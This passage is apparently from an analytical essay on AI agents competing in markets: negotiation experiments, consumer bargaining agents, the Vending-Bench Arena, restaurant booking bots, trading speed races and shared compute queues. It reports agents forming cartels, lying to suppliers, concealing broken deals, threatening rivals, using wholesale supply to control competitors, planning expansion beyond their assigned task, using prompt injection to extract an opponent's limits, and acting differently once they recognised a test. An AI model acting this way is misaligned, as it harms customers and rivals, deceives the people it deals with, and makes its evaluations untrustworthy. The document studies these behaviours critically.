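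The scoring therefore helped restrain the injecting agent. A customer who cared only about price would have chosen it, and because each pair of agents met only in single encounters, nobody could refuse to deal with it the next time. Vaccaro and colleagues leave repeated negotiations to later research. The injecting agent came closest of any in these experiments to seeking access that nobody had granted it, but it obtained only one opponent's price limits, which are of little use after the deal is done.

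Instructions probably mattered more here than in Project Deal because people refined them through testing, rather than mentioning a preference in a short interview. A small model may also benefit more from being told how to prepare. Effective prompts are easy to copy, so an advantage based on injection would shrink as others learned to use it or block it. But an agent that prepares carefully and finds mutually useful concessions still benefits its principal when other agents do the same.

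Realtid, citing the Financial Times, writes that Anthropic has been asking law firms how human representatives push for a client while keeping the outcome reasonable. One idea was for users to sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. If the other side could read the document, it might also work as the visible commitment that strategic delegation requires.

### Shoppers' agents against companies' agents

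Many companies earn money from customers who forget a subscription or give up on a refund. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* reports an estimate by Groundwork Collaborative, a US advocacy group, that such chores cost Americans $165 billion a year in wasted time, fees and surcharges. An agent can wait on hold without getting bored, so it could recover some of this for its user.

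NEPM's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes a retired man in Houston who gave the AI agent Muse access to his inbox. Muse noticed that shirts he had bought for about $70 were now on sale. When the shop refused to match the lower price, Muse suggested asking for a one-time courtesy exception, and he got $54.11 back. Muse also phoned companies to cancel one of his subscriptions and bargain down another, which saved him about $500 a year.

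Clubic's *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards* describes an engineer who had ChatGPT negotiate with Verizon's customer service for just over an hour. ChatGPT cut his monthly internet bill from $94.99 to $69.99 and obtained a $47.50 credit. Comcast had already offered him a faster connection for $50. Any customer with that offer could have threatened to leave, so the agent may have helped more by persisting for an hour than by adding bargaining strength.

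Clubic also cites Business Insider's calculation that American car and home insurers would lose $2.8 billion in premiums a year if 5% of customers used an agent and each got 10% off. The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* presents this as a contest between households and firms over who keeps the savings from AI. The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* warns that it could become a costly arms race.

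Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase already bar agents from carrying out transactions for customers. Neale Mahoney, a Stanford economist who helped write Groundwork's report, told CBS News that companies have an incentive to block agents that make it harder to increase revenue. Some French telecom operators use their own AI agents in customer service, so a customer's agent might have to bargain with another agent. American retailers also use AI for "surveillance pricing", estimating the price at which each customer would leave.

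A company can also change the price from which the bargaining starts. Suppose an internet provider has 100 customers. Eighty never complain and pay $95 a month, while 20 threaten to leave and pay $70, so the average is $90. If AI agents threaten to leave on behalf of all 100, the provider can charge everyone $90. The 80 then save $5 each, the 20 pay $20 more each, and the provider's revenue stays the same. The old discount was partly a positional good, since the provider could afford it only because most customers did not ask for it. Customers as a group save money only if the provider cannot hold the average at $90, for example because a competitor offers $50.

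In American health insurance, both sides use AI. Insurers use it to process claims and decide in advance whether to cover treatment. The Iola Register's *AI vs. AI* describes free tools that help patients draft appeals when an insurer refuses to pay. In a 2025 survey, 41% of doctors and other providers said insurers denied more than a tenth of their claims, up from 30% three years earlier. Insurers had reasons to automate before patients had such tools, so the increase doesn't show that they were responding to patients' AI. Carmel Shachar, who teaches health law at Harvard, warned of an "AI-enabled treadmill that just speeds up".

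There is therefore still little evidence of an arms race, apart from the blocking, and little evidence of lasting savings. The evidence for savings is mostly individual success stories, some from people who work for companies that make agents, and these cannot show whether customers as a whole now pay less.

### New trades and redistributed money

The $54.11 refund moved money from a shop to a customer without creating any. It may still be a good thing, especially if companies that can no longer profit from forgetfulness have to compete on price instead. But time spent arguing over a refund, whether by people or machines, reduces the total the two sides have between them. By contrast, one woman in the CBS report used an agent to book an appointment with her electricity company and saved about 40 minutes of phone calls without anyone else losing that time.

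Project Deal also produced trades that would probably not have happened otherwise. People sold things they no longer wanted, and one employee's agent arranged for a colleague to spend a day with her dog. Those gains came from having agents, and it is less clear that stronger agents add many more. In *E-Commerce Bench*, only 73 of the 12,060 completed negotiations in the main count ended without a deal, so the better models' advantage came almost entirely from price.

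The best evidence that stronger agents create value comes from simulated bargaining between buyers and suppliers in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). More capable models realised more of the available surplus and were better at avoiding contracts that harmed their own side. The agents reached agreement about 99% of the time and realised about 95% of the surplus, but they took three rounds on average, while ideal negotiators would have needed one or two. After accounting for delay, only about 66% of the surplus remained. An upgrade that makes agents settle sooner could therefore pay for itself for both principals, but if stronger agents hold out longer for a better price, both may lose more than the upgrade fee.

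The experiments give good evidence that stronger agents bargain better, but almost none that they accumulate more general resources. The agents in Project Deal could not enlarge their budgets, collect contacts or save money for another week, so no such tendency could have appeared. A stronger model is itself a general resource, but the principal chooses it and the agent does not acquire it. The shoppers' agents did gain broad access, including to inboxes and bank records, but their users granted it because the agents needed it to find forgotten subscriptions.

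## Market competition, cartels and control over rivals

The agents in Project Deal traded for a week on fixed budgets, while Vending-Bench, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, covers a simulated year. An agent runs a vending machine and can reinvest its earnings, so over the year it can build up money, contacts and control over other people's supplies. In a version called the Arena, several agents compete. Some have formed cartels, in which sellers agree to keep prices up, and a few have tried to control what their rivals charge.

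### How the Arena works

In Andon Labs' single-player game *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee for its vending machine. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. Sales vary with the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or try bait-and-switch, others go out of business, and customers write in to demand refunds. The game ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year of play takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

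In the Arena, the agents each run their own machine at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, and report a rival to the management for unfair behaviour. Customers almost always buy whatever is cheapest, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so undercutting a rival by one cent can take nearly all of its sales. In the games of July 2026, the agents wrote to each other under human names. They knew that the other operators were AI systems but not which models, according to Inc. Russia.

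### What the agents were told to do

The agent's principal is a fictional company called Vendings and Stuff. In the single-player game, the agent's primary goal is to maximise profits and its bank balance over the year, and its instructions state that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. Andon Labs describes the Arena as the same game with competition added, in which "all scoring is individual". It also describes winning Vending-Bench as maximising the money balance over time. An Arena agent's task is therefore apparently to make as much money as it can, rather than to make more than its rivals.

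An agent that can spend $100 to cost a rival $500 should do so if it wants to beat that rival, but not if it wants to maximise its own balance. A price agreement that brings every seller an extra $1,000 helps an agent that cares about its balance, but not one that cares only about finishing first. Cartels therefore fit a mandate to maximise a balance, while hurting a rival at a loss would suggest that an agent cared about rank. Press accounts often confuse the two goals. For example, Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* gives the objective as "maximize profit / win the competition".

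Because the mandate is to make money, an agent that builds up a large bank balance is doing what its instructions require. In the concert example, money was a general resource that an agent might gather on the way to getting tickets. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) presents the original benchmark partly as a test of whether models can acquire capital, which many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require. But a high score shows only that an agent can acquire money when told to. Control over other operators, or a business that had grown beyond the one machine the agent was given, would be better evidence that the agent was acquiring more than its task calls for.

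### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel of all four agents in its game. According to Claude World, it persuaded Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. When GPT-5.2 ran short of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22% to 75%. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later. Andon Labs later wrote that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview had all behaved in deceptive and power-seeking ways, such as lying about refunds and using control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

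Claude Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May, behaved better. The company found no deception and no use of supplies as leverage. The model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and in one game it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% under an agreement. It also threatened rivals that broke such agreements, warning one that it and an ally had "far deeper reserves" and that the rival would run out of money first in a price war. As in the concert example, the agent used a visible reserve as pressure, here to make a rival raise its prices again. Andon Labs does not count the threat as power-seeking, but the agent was using money it had properly earned to influence another business.

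Claude Fable 5 moved back towards the earlier behaviour in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs ran 24 more business simulations in a separate set. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But the share of its emails that were about coordination was more than twice Opus 4.8's, so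 email volume explains only part of the difference.

Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, played in the July games. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost them $1.50. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5 sold no water overnight and matched the new price the next day. Sol then complained to the management and demanded that Opus 5 be penalised or disqualified.

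Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games. It broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 dropped a deal with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week while both competitors undercut Kimi K3. The number of agreements an agent broke partly depends on how many it made. GPT-5.5 never joined a cartel, so it had no cartel agreements to break.

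Opus 5 also began selling goods wholesale without being asked. It offered competitors discounts only if they kept to retail prices that suited Opus 5, and threatened a price war if they refused. Inc. Russia adds that Opus 5 planned to set up a second machine, although its job was to run one.

The newest games, in September, had no cartels. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, and the other two agents did not collude either. All three still lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol made more money than any of the July competitors had, so the September games show that newer or richer agents don't always collude more. Changes in training may explain why conduct changed so much between versions.

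Reports of the July games often attach the wrong balance to Opus 5. Its average of $11,182 was a record at the time, but for the single-player game. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both give it as the result of the competitive one. In the Arena, Opus 5 averaged about $7,000, slightly less than Sol, while Kimi K3 averaged about $3,200, according to TechFeed. For the models with figures for both games, the average balances are:

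| Model | Alone | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All five earned between 12% and 37% less in the Arena. The mistake makes collusion and broken promises look like the source of a record profit. But Opus 5 set its record when there was nobody to collude with, and in the Arena it lost narrowly to an agent that broke far fewer agreements.

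### Why control of supplies is worth having

Sol's one-cent betrayal shows how fragile a price agreement is. Suppose 60 people a day buy water from three machines, and all of them choose the cheapest, dividing evenly when prices are equal. At the agreed price of $2.15, with a cost of $1.50, each seller makes $13 a day. A seller that drops to $2.14 gets all 60 customers and makes $38.40 that day, a gain of $25.40. If the other two match it the next morning and all three stay at $2.14, each makes $12.80 a day. The cheat then loses 20 cents a day compared with the agreement, so it takes 127 days to lose what it gained on the first.

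Matching a cheat's price therefore hardly punishes the cheat. A price war that pushed the price down to cost would take away the whole $13 a day, leaving the cheat worse off within two days. But a price war costs the other sellers just as much, so a rival may doubt that they would start one. An agent's threat is easier to believe if it can show that it has large reserves.

An agent that controls supplies can punish a rival at less cost to itself. Suppose one seller buys water in bulk and resells it to another at $1.20 a bottle, provided the second seller charges at least $2.15. The second seller now makes $19 a day. If it undercuts the others by a cent, it makes $56.40 on the first day, but then it loses the discount, the others match its price, and it falls back to $12.80 a day. Its losses exceed what it gained after about six days instead of 127. The supplier gives up only its wholesale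 profit and doesn't have to lower its own prices below everyone else's.

That is why Opus 5's move into wholesaling counts as broader acquisition, unlike undercutting. An agent needs only its own machine to undercut a competitor, and doing so benefits customers and gives the agent no lasting hold over anyone. A wholesale business with conditions attached gives an agent some control over a competitor's prices on every product it supplies, for as long as the competitor depends on it. Fable 5's plan had the same purpose. In terms of the concert example, a year of daily sales is hundreds of contests, so an agent can use one source of influence repeatedly.

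Most other conduct in the Arena falls short of this. Selling chocolate bars to a desperate competitor at a high markup earns money, which is the agent's task, and the competitor can find another supplier the following week. Sending rivals to expensive suppliers weakens them without giving the agent anything it could use elsewhere. A price agreement is a borderline case, because each member gains some influence over the others' prices, but only while the others choose to keep to it. A second machine would certainly be broader acquisition, but it would also be profitable without competitors, so Opus 5's plan for one is poor evidence that rivals drove it to expand.

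Agents lie to suppliers even when they have no rivals. While playing alone, Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. Retail Systems states that misconduct is more pronounced in the Arena than in the single-player game, but part of that difference is unavoidable, since an agent on its own has nobody to form a cartel with. Testing whether competition makes agents less honest would require comparing how often they do things that are possible in both games, such as inventing a quote or ignoring a refund request.

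There is little evidence that cartels or control over rivals helped the fictional vending company. Fable 5 was the only agent to propose price-fixing in its Arena games, and it finished last. GPT-6 Sol won three of its four games without colluding. The games were few, and the models differ in many other ways. Opus 4.8, for example, lost money to fraudulent suppliers, which had nothing to do with how it treated rivals. Still, if the extra influence did not raise the company's balance, seeking it went beyond the best reply even for a principal who cared about money and had no scruples.

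### Rivals that settle

Competing agents can also agree, sometimes quickly, to stop competing. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents played a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers set prices and compete for the same customers. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, one agent told the others in the first round that a price war would only destroy everyone's margins, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

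Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but equal prices alone don't prove it. Sellers with the same costs would also end up with equal prices under full competition, because each would undercut the rest until the price fell to cost. The two cases differ in how far the price stays above cost, and Anthropic doesn't report price levels for the version without direct channels.

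In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents built on GPT-4 set prices against each other over hundreds of rounds. The agents could not communicate with each other, and they were told to earn long-run profits, with no mention of collusion. Prices still settled above the competitive level. Small differences in the wording of the instructions affected prices a good deal. Agents charged less when reminded that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, but their prices were still above the competitive level. The researchers also examined the agents' reasoning and found that fear of a price war helped keep prices high.

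A shop owner who tells an agent to "maximise my profit over the long run" may get one that takes part in something like a cartel, even though the owner never thought about competitors and the agent never contacted any. Such collusion is hard to prove because there may be no message in which anyone agrees to it. It is also hard to say whether the owner wanted it.

Anthropic attributes the collusion in its game partly to the agents' similarity. Copies of one model tend to choose the same action in the same situation, so each needs little persuasion that the others will also set a high price. But similarity doesn't reliably produce cooperation. In another of its experiments, agents playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma all betrayed one another at the same moment and did badly, even though they could talk to each other. In a third, agents sabotaged each other's software work. The agents in the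 Arena came from different companies, which may be one reason their agreements broke down so often.

The Arena also has a fixed last day, which in theory should prevent cartels. On that day a seller can undercut the others without fear of retaliation. Everyone can foresee this, so sellers have no good reason to keep prices high the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. The agents formed cartels anyway, just as people in laboratory games often cooperate despite the same reasoning. Betrayals such as Sol's, which came as soon as the others had agreed, had more to do with the quick profit on the first day than with the approach of the last.

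### Less waste between rivals, more power over customers

In Tullock's raffle, rivals that agree to spend less save money that would have gone to nobody, but in price competition, the money a seller gives up by cutting its price goes to its customers. In the invented water market, a price war down to cost leaves the three sellers with no profit. Their agreement earns them a combined $39 a day, all of it from the 60 people who buy water. Customers who would have paid $1.80 go without, which benefits nobody.

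A cartel does save the sellers effort and money. They no longer have to watch each other's listings all day, write threatening emails or keep cash in reserve for the next price war. Like an agreement among the gym members to switch off the agents that watch the booking page, a cartel brings the agents' behavior closer to what their principals would choose jointly. Unlike the gym members' agreement, however, it benefits its members at other people's expense.

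No single seller can force customers to pay a high price, because if one machine charges $2.15 and the next charges $1.60, people will buy from the cheaper one. When the sellers agree on a price, they remove that alternative. If an experiment measured only what rivals spent fighting each other, a successful cartel would therefore look like an improvement, even though the agents' combined influence over everyone else would be at its greatest.

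A few of the agents' acts made matters worse for both the rivals and their customers. Opus 5 ran a wholesale business, negotiated agreements, broke them and threatened price wars, partly to keep retail prices up. Building and policing a cartel takes effort without saving the rivals anything, and customers pay more.

### Knowing that it was a simulation

The agents often knew that the customers buying their drinks were simulated. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund for this reason. People who play ruthlessly at Monopoly aren't usually ruthless in business, and a model that fixes the price of water in a simulation might likewise not do so in a real market. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied that people can generally tell a game from real life, but nobody has established that current models can. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers also caution that the benchmark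 provides individual observations more than a sound basis for ranking models by reliability.

Knowing about the test can also make an agent more careful. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it thought the simulation might punish it. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that in November, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and recalled details of the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came twelfth. Researchers therefore can't know in advance which way test awareness will skew the results, and a model that behaves well in the Arena may be guessing what the examiners want.

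The results also seem to conflict with Anthropic's tests. According to TechFeed, the company's release material for Opus 5 reported the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, five days before Andon Labs published the July games. Both findings can be right if the model is honest in most situations but less so when it has a year to maximise its balance while competing with rivals. Standard tests would then be a poor guide to how an agent behaves in a market, and Arena results would not generalise well to other settings.

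A test with real money would avoid part of this problem. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. Early entrants include the sites Same Day Funeral Programs, which had lost $503 on two sales, and Santa Picked Up, which had lost $177 on four. The results so far are of little use for studying cartels because, judging by their names, these two businesses are unlikely to compete for the same customers.

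### Complaints that nobody answered

The management in the July games accepted complaints but never acted on them. An agent that had reported a rival and seen nothing happen had good reason to think it could safely break the rules too. This probably affected some models more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, turned down collusion because it considered honesty more important than short-term gains. Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it, concluded that price coordination did not seem to be against the rules, and went ahead. An agent that reasons this way might well follow the rules if complaints led to fines.

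The Arena's agents competed in a market without an enforcer, so the results probably overstate how often the same agents would openly fix prices in a market that had one. Some real markets have almost no enforcement, though. Nobody closely polices a dozen agents reselling concert tickets, and an authority can fine a cartel only after discovering it. Rivals can also use enforcement against each other, as Sol did when it tried to have Opus 5 disqualified over an agreement that Sol itself had broken.

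Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model drew the line according to how easily someone could detect an act, since quiet price-fixing is harder to spot than fraud. If so, an enforcer would have to find hidden agreements as well as answer complaints. A less worrying possibility is that the model learned to avoid insurance fraud simply because it is a more familiar crime.

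### Human firms do this too

Companies formed cartels long before they had AI agents, and suppliers have often used discounts to influence what shops charge. The incentives in the invented water market would be the same for three people with vending machines. The Arena's results show that AI agents will sometimes act on these incentives without anyone suggesting it. Because the Arena has no human players, it cannot show whether agents collude more than people would with the same instructions and passive management.

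But the comparison with human firms doesn't settle what a principal would have chosen. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States under the Sherman Act, and managers have gone to prison for it. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that a proposed arrangement could break this law, then moved towards a similar arrangement. A few owners might accept that risk for enough money. Most people who ask an agent to run a vending machine would be horrified to learn that it had illegally fixed the price of bottled water on their behalf, especially since they would have to answer for it in court.

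## Queues, bookings and shared computer systems

The sellers in the Arena competed through prices. A small restaurant seldom raises its prices when too many people want a table, so diners compete to book first. Sun Moon Studio in Oakland, California, has a Michelin star and twelve seats, and lists its weekend tables several weeks ahead. A New York Times writer had tried to book there, but other people took every slot immediately. In an account of a test that The Indian Express republished in October 2026, the writer told Muse and dots that tables were highly competitive and that the agents could book any that became available. Both failed repeatedly. Then dots reported that it had reached the confirmation screen for a table in late November.

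One success after many failures is weak evidence, and a patient person might also have got a table. But tables become available at set times or when somebody cancels, and an agent can watch for them all day. The writer suggests using agents the same way to buy concert tickets, trainers and game consoles.

Resellers had automated restaurant bookings long before personal agents existed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Reservation scalpers are headed for Philly. Can restaurants clap back?* (2026) describes people who use bots to take free reservations and sell them. Tables at the most sought-after Italian restaurants and bars in New York, Chicago and Miami fetch $350 to $1,700 on the website Appointment Trader, and several states and cities have banned such sales without the restaurant's consent. Personal agents give ordinary diners a similar tool, so automated competition for tables could spread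 from a few resellers to diners in general.

### When every diner has an agent

Suppose a cancellation frees a restaurant table at a random moment, and the first to notice gets it. A diner who checks the page every ten minutes notices after five minutes on average. An agent that checks every 0.4 seconds notices after 0.2 seconds on average, so it almost always gets the table before that diner.

If both diners have agents, the advantage depends on which one checks more often. An agent that checks k times as often as its rival, where k is at least 1, wins with a chance of

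1 − 1/(2k)

An agent that checks for a table twice as often as its only rival therefore gets it three times in four. Extra effort counts for more here than in Tullock's raffle, where twice the effort wins only two times in three. With any number of equal agents, checking 1% more often raises an agent's chance by about 1% of what it was. Each agent therefore gains by adding checks until they cost as much as its average winnings. If the table is worth $20 to each of a hundred diners, each spends 20 cents, and together they spend $20, the table's whole value.

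If 100 agents compete for one table and each check costs a hundredth of a cent, each agent checks 2,000 times and the booking system answers 200,000 requests. Each diner has a one in a hundred chance of getting the table, the same as if nobody used an agent.

An agent can also check for openings so often that its principal loses access to a booking service. Ynet's *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם* (2026) describes an investor who asked an Instinct agent for a table at a popular Manhattan steakhouse. The agent made about 200 requests an hour to Resy, and checked every 0.4 seconds when new tables appeared. It got no table, and Resy blocked the investor's account. The block also ruled out other bookings, which the investor discovered only when trying to book a different meal, with parents. Resy later restored the account but said it does not allow outside bots.

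Some British restaurant owners now rely more on telephone bookings because AI agents can refresh a booking page thousands of times and take every free table, according to The Insider's summary of a November 2026 Guardian report. Jeremy King, who owns three London restaurants, says a good table is easier to get by phone. The co-owner of Bouchon Racine, another London restaurant, answers the calls himself. When a caller with an almost human voice admitted to being an AI system, he told it never to ring again.

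When one person takes a restaurant's bookings by phone, checking quickly loses most of its benefit, but people the restaurant already knows have an advantage. Al Bayan's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يعيد المطاعم إلى الوراء!* (2026) quotes a woman who books restaurants for celebrities and depends on calls, WhatsApp and personal relationships. Diners can also pay for access instead of competing on speed. *The restaurant reservation wars show no signs of slowing down* (Valinsky, 2026) reports that Dorsia, a membership service with 30,000 paying members, charges between $200 and $25,000 a year for access to sought-after tables and makes diners prepay a minimum amount on each booking.

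Contacts and memberships are general resources because they help get reservations for many dinners. If restaurants stop rewarding agents for checking quickly, an agent with a long mandate has more reason to acquire them, as in the concert example. But Dorsia is four years old, so personal agents did not create the demand for it.

Automated booking can also leave tables empty. In MS NOW's *Not just Taylor Swift tickets*, the head of a New York restaurant association says no-shows rose from around 5% to as high as 30% when scalpers reserved tables in bulk. The association was supporting a law against resale, so it had a reason to stress the worst cases. An empty table is a different kind of loss from money spent on checking, because nobody gets to use the table.

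Most restaurants, though, want more customers. OpenTable (2026), a booking company, reports that its links with AI services brought in 17 times as many seated diners as a year earlier, though it doesn't give the starting number. An agent that books a table on a quiet Tuesday takes nothing from anyone, because the table is not a positional good. Some companies still restrict agents. According to UA.News' *Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents*, Delta does not let them book flights, and Yelp admits them only under a paid licence.

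### The speed race in financial markets

Stock markets show what can happen when everyone automates a race to be first. In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied a futures contract and a fund that follow the same index of American shares. Their prices normally move together, but not from one millisecond to the next. When the futures price rises, a fast trader can sell the futures and buy the fund before the fund's price rises too.

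According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, the median duration of such an opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the opportunities stayed just as profitable. Although traders had become much faster, they still had the same reason to compete on speed.

To estimate how much is at stake across a whole market, researchers need data on both completed trades and orders that arrived too late, but ordinary market records leave out the late orders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the exchange's replies to failed orders. A race occurs when several traders try to take or cancel the same outdated price at almost the same moment and some fail. The data covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according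 to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

Aquilina and colleagues found about 537 races a day for each of the hundred largest companies on the exchange. The winner most often led by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than the first loser's because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them.

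The average race was worth only about £2, but applying London's results to other exchanges gives an estimated total of roughly $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race, according to Lime's *So, How Do You Measure the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race?*.

The $5 billion is the total prize, which is separate from what firms spend on speed. If firms compete as hard as equal rivals in an all-pay auction, their spending should approach the prize, but a few firms with a lasting advantage could keep a good part of it. Other investors pay either way, because a trader who posts a price risks having a faster firm exploit it when the market moves, and so offers everybody slightly worse terms. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating these races, for example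 by handling orders in batches, would cut this cost of trading by 17%.

A fast connection helps in every race, and with 537 races a day for each of a hundred companies, there are more than 50,000 a day. Like the concert membership, a microwave link between two cities pays because one purchase serves many contests, though nobody would build one to win a single £2. The race therefore supports the step in the argument from rivalry to general resources. It is not evidence that agents go beyond their mandates, since the trading firms chose to buy the cables, the links and the space beside the exchanges. Each firm's spending is a best reply to the others', although they would save money by agreeing to be slower.

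### A flooded job queue

In one experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, agents managed queues of jobs for a computer system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that checked up to 30 times a second whether the system would take their jobs. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The result resembles the invented booking page, but several causes could have produced it. The agents may have been rivals, each asking more often to get its jobs in ahead of the others'. They may have been so similar that they all chose the same obvious method, without trying to beat one another. Or they may not have known about one another, and each treated a rejected job as a fault and tried again. A log of the requests would look much the same in all three cases.

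The remedies differ, however. Rivals need a rule or a price that makes extra requests less worthwhile, similar agents need a reason to act differently from one another, and agents unaware of each other need information. Anthropic attributes the flood mainly to similarity and suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules. The forum could also help rivals, but only if they followed those rules.

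Agents can crowd one another out even when they serve the same person. *R³-Bench* (2026) cites research finding that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run at least three agents at once in a given week. These agents may share a single quota. If one agent uses it up, the principal gains no advantage over anyone else, and the choice that is best for the principal is also the best joint choice, since no other principal is involved.

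### Rivals that can see the damage

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the test that comes closest to isolating rivalry. Five agents, which handled images, text, video, code and voice, shared a server with 20 units of computing power. In each of five rounds, every agent requested between 2 and 8 units, and its score for its own task rose with the amount it received. If the total requested, S, exceeded 20, the server multiplied each request by (20/S)².

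The fair request is 4 units each, which uses the server fully. But an agent gains by asking for 8, whatever the others do:

| What one agent receives | Other four ask for 4 each | Other four ask for 8 each |
|---|---|---|
| It asks for 4 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| It asks for 8 | 5.6 | 2.0 |

When all five ask for 8, each receives 2, half of what it would have received if all had asked for 4. The agents are in the same position as the gym members whose agents watch the booking page, except that they lose computing power rather than wasting effort, since making a request takes none.

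Huang, Jiang and colleagues gave the agents three versions of their goals. One put the agent's own task first and avoiding overload second, another reversed the order, and a third gave both goals without ranking them. Agents told to put their own task first overloaded the server most, but overload persisted under all three versions. After every round the agents received a report of the allocations and cuts, yet some still refused to lower their requests and left that to others.

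Ignorance is a poor explanation for this, because the agents could see what was happening. They asked for less when their own task came second, which suggests rivalry, since agents that simply chose alike would have had no reason to do so. But rivalry can't explain everything, because even agents whose first duty was to avoid overload failed to settle on 4 units each, which takes one line of arithmetic to work out. The experiment also had only five rounds and a few repetitions, so it is weak evidence about whether agents would learn to share over a longer period.

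A principal could easily write the self-first version without meaning any harm. "Make the best video you can" puts the agent's own task first and doesn't mention the server's other users. In this test, telling agents to consider the whole system reduced waste, but if only one principal had done this, that principal would have received less computing power while the others took more.

### Agents that choose alike

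Agents can waste a shared resource even when crowding is against their own interests. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (November 2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari tested 16 agents that each had one job to send to either of two simulated servers. The main server, A, broke down and later recovered, but an outdated status report still showed it as unavailable.

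In the decisive part of the test, nine jobs remained with one round left. Server A could take six jobs and server B two, so eight of the nine could succeed. Ezaki and colleagues showed every agent a record of a job that A had just completed. With four of the five models, the agents then sent nearly all their jobs to A, so about six succeeded and B was almost unused. Agents using the fifth model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent more jobs to B than to A and completed 4.9 on average.

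If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of success at A and is certain to succeed at B. A rival that understood this would sometimes choose B. Ezaki and colleagues calculate that selfish agents in equilibrium would each choose A with a probability of 0.81 and would finish 7.3 jobs between them. They would waste less than one job on average, compared with the two wasted when every agent chose A.

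Not knowing how many other agents remained didn't cause the problem either. When the researchers showed agents this number, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose A every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose A more often with one layout of the status report and less often with another, so its average didn't change.

The researchers then added a number to each agent's instructions without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. Across the whole experiment, the two arrangements used exactly the same instructions, and only the grouping changed. The jobs completed, out of a possible eight, were:

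| | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

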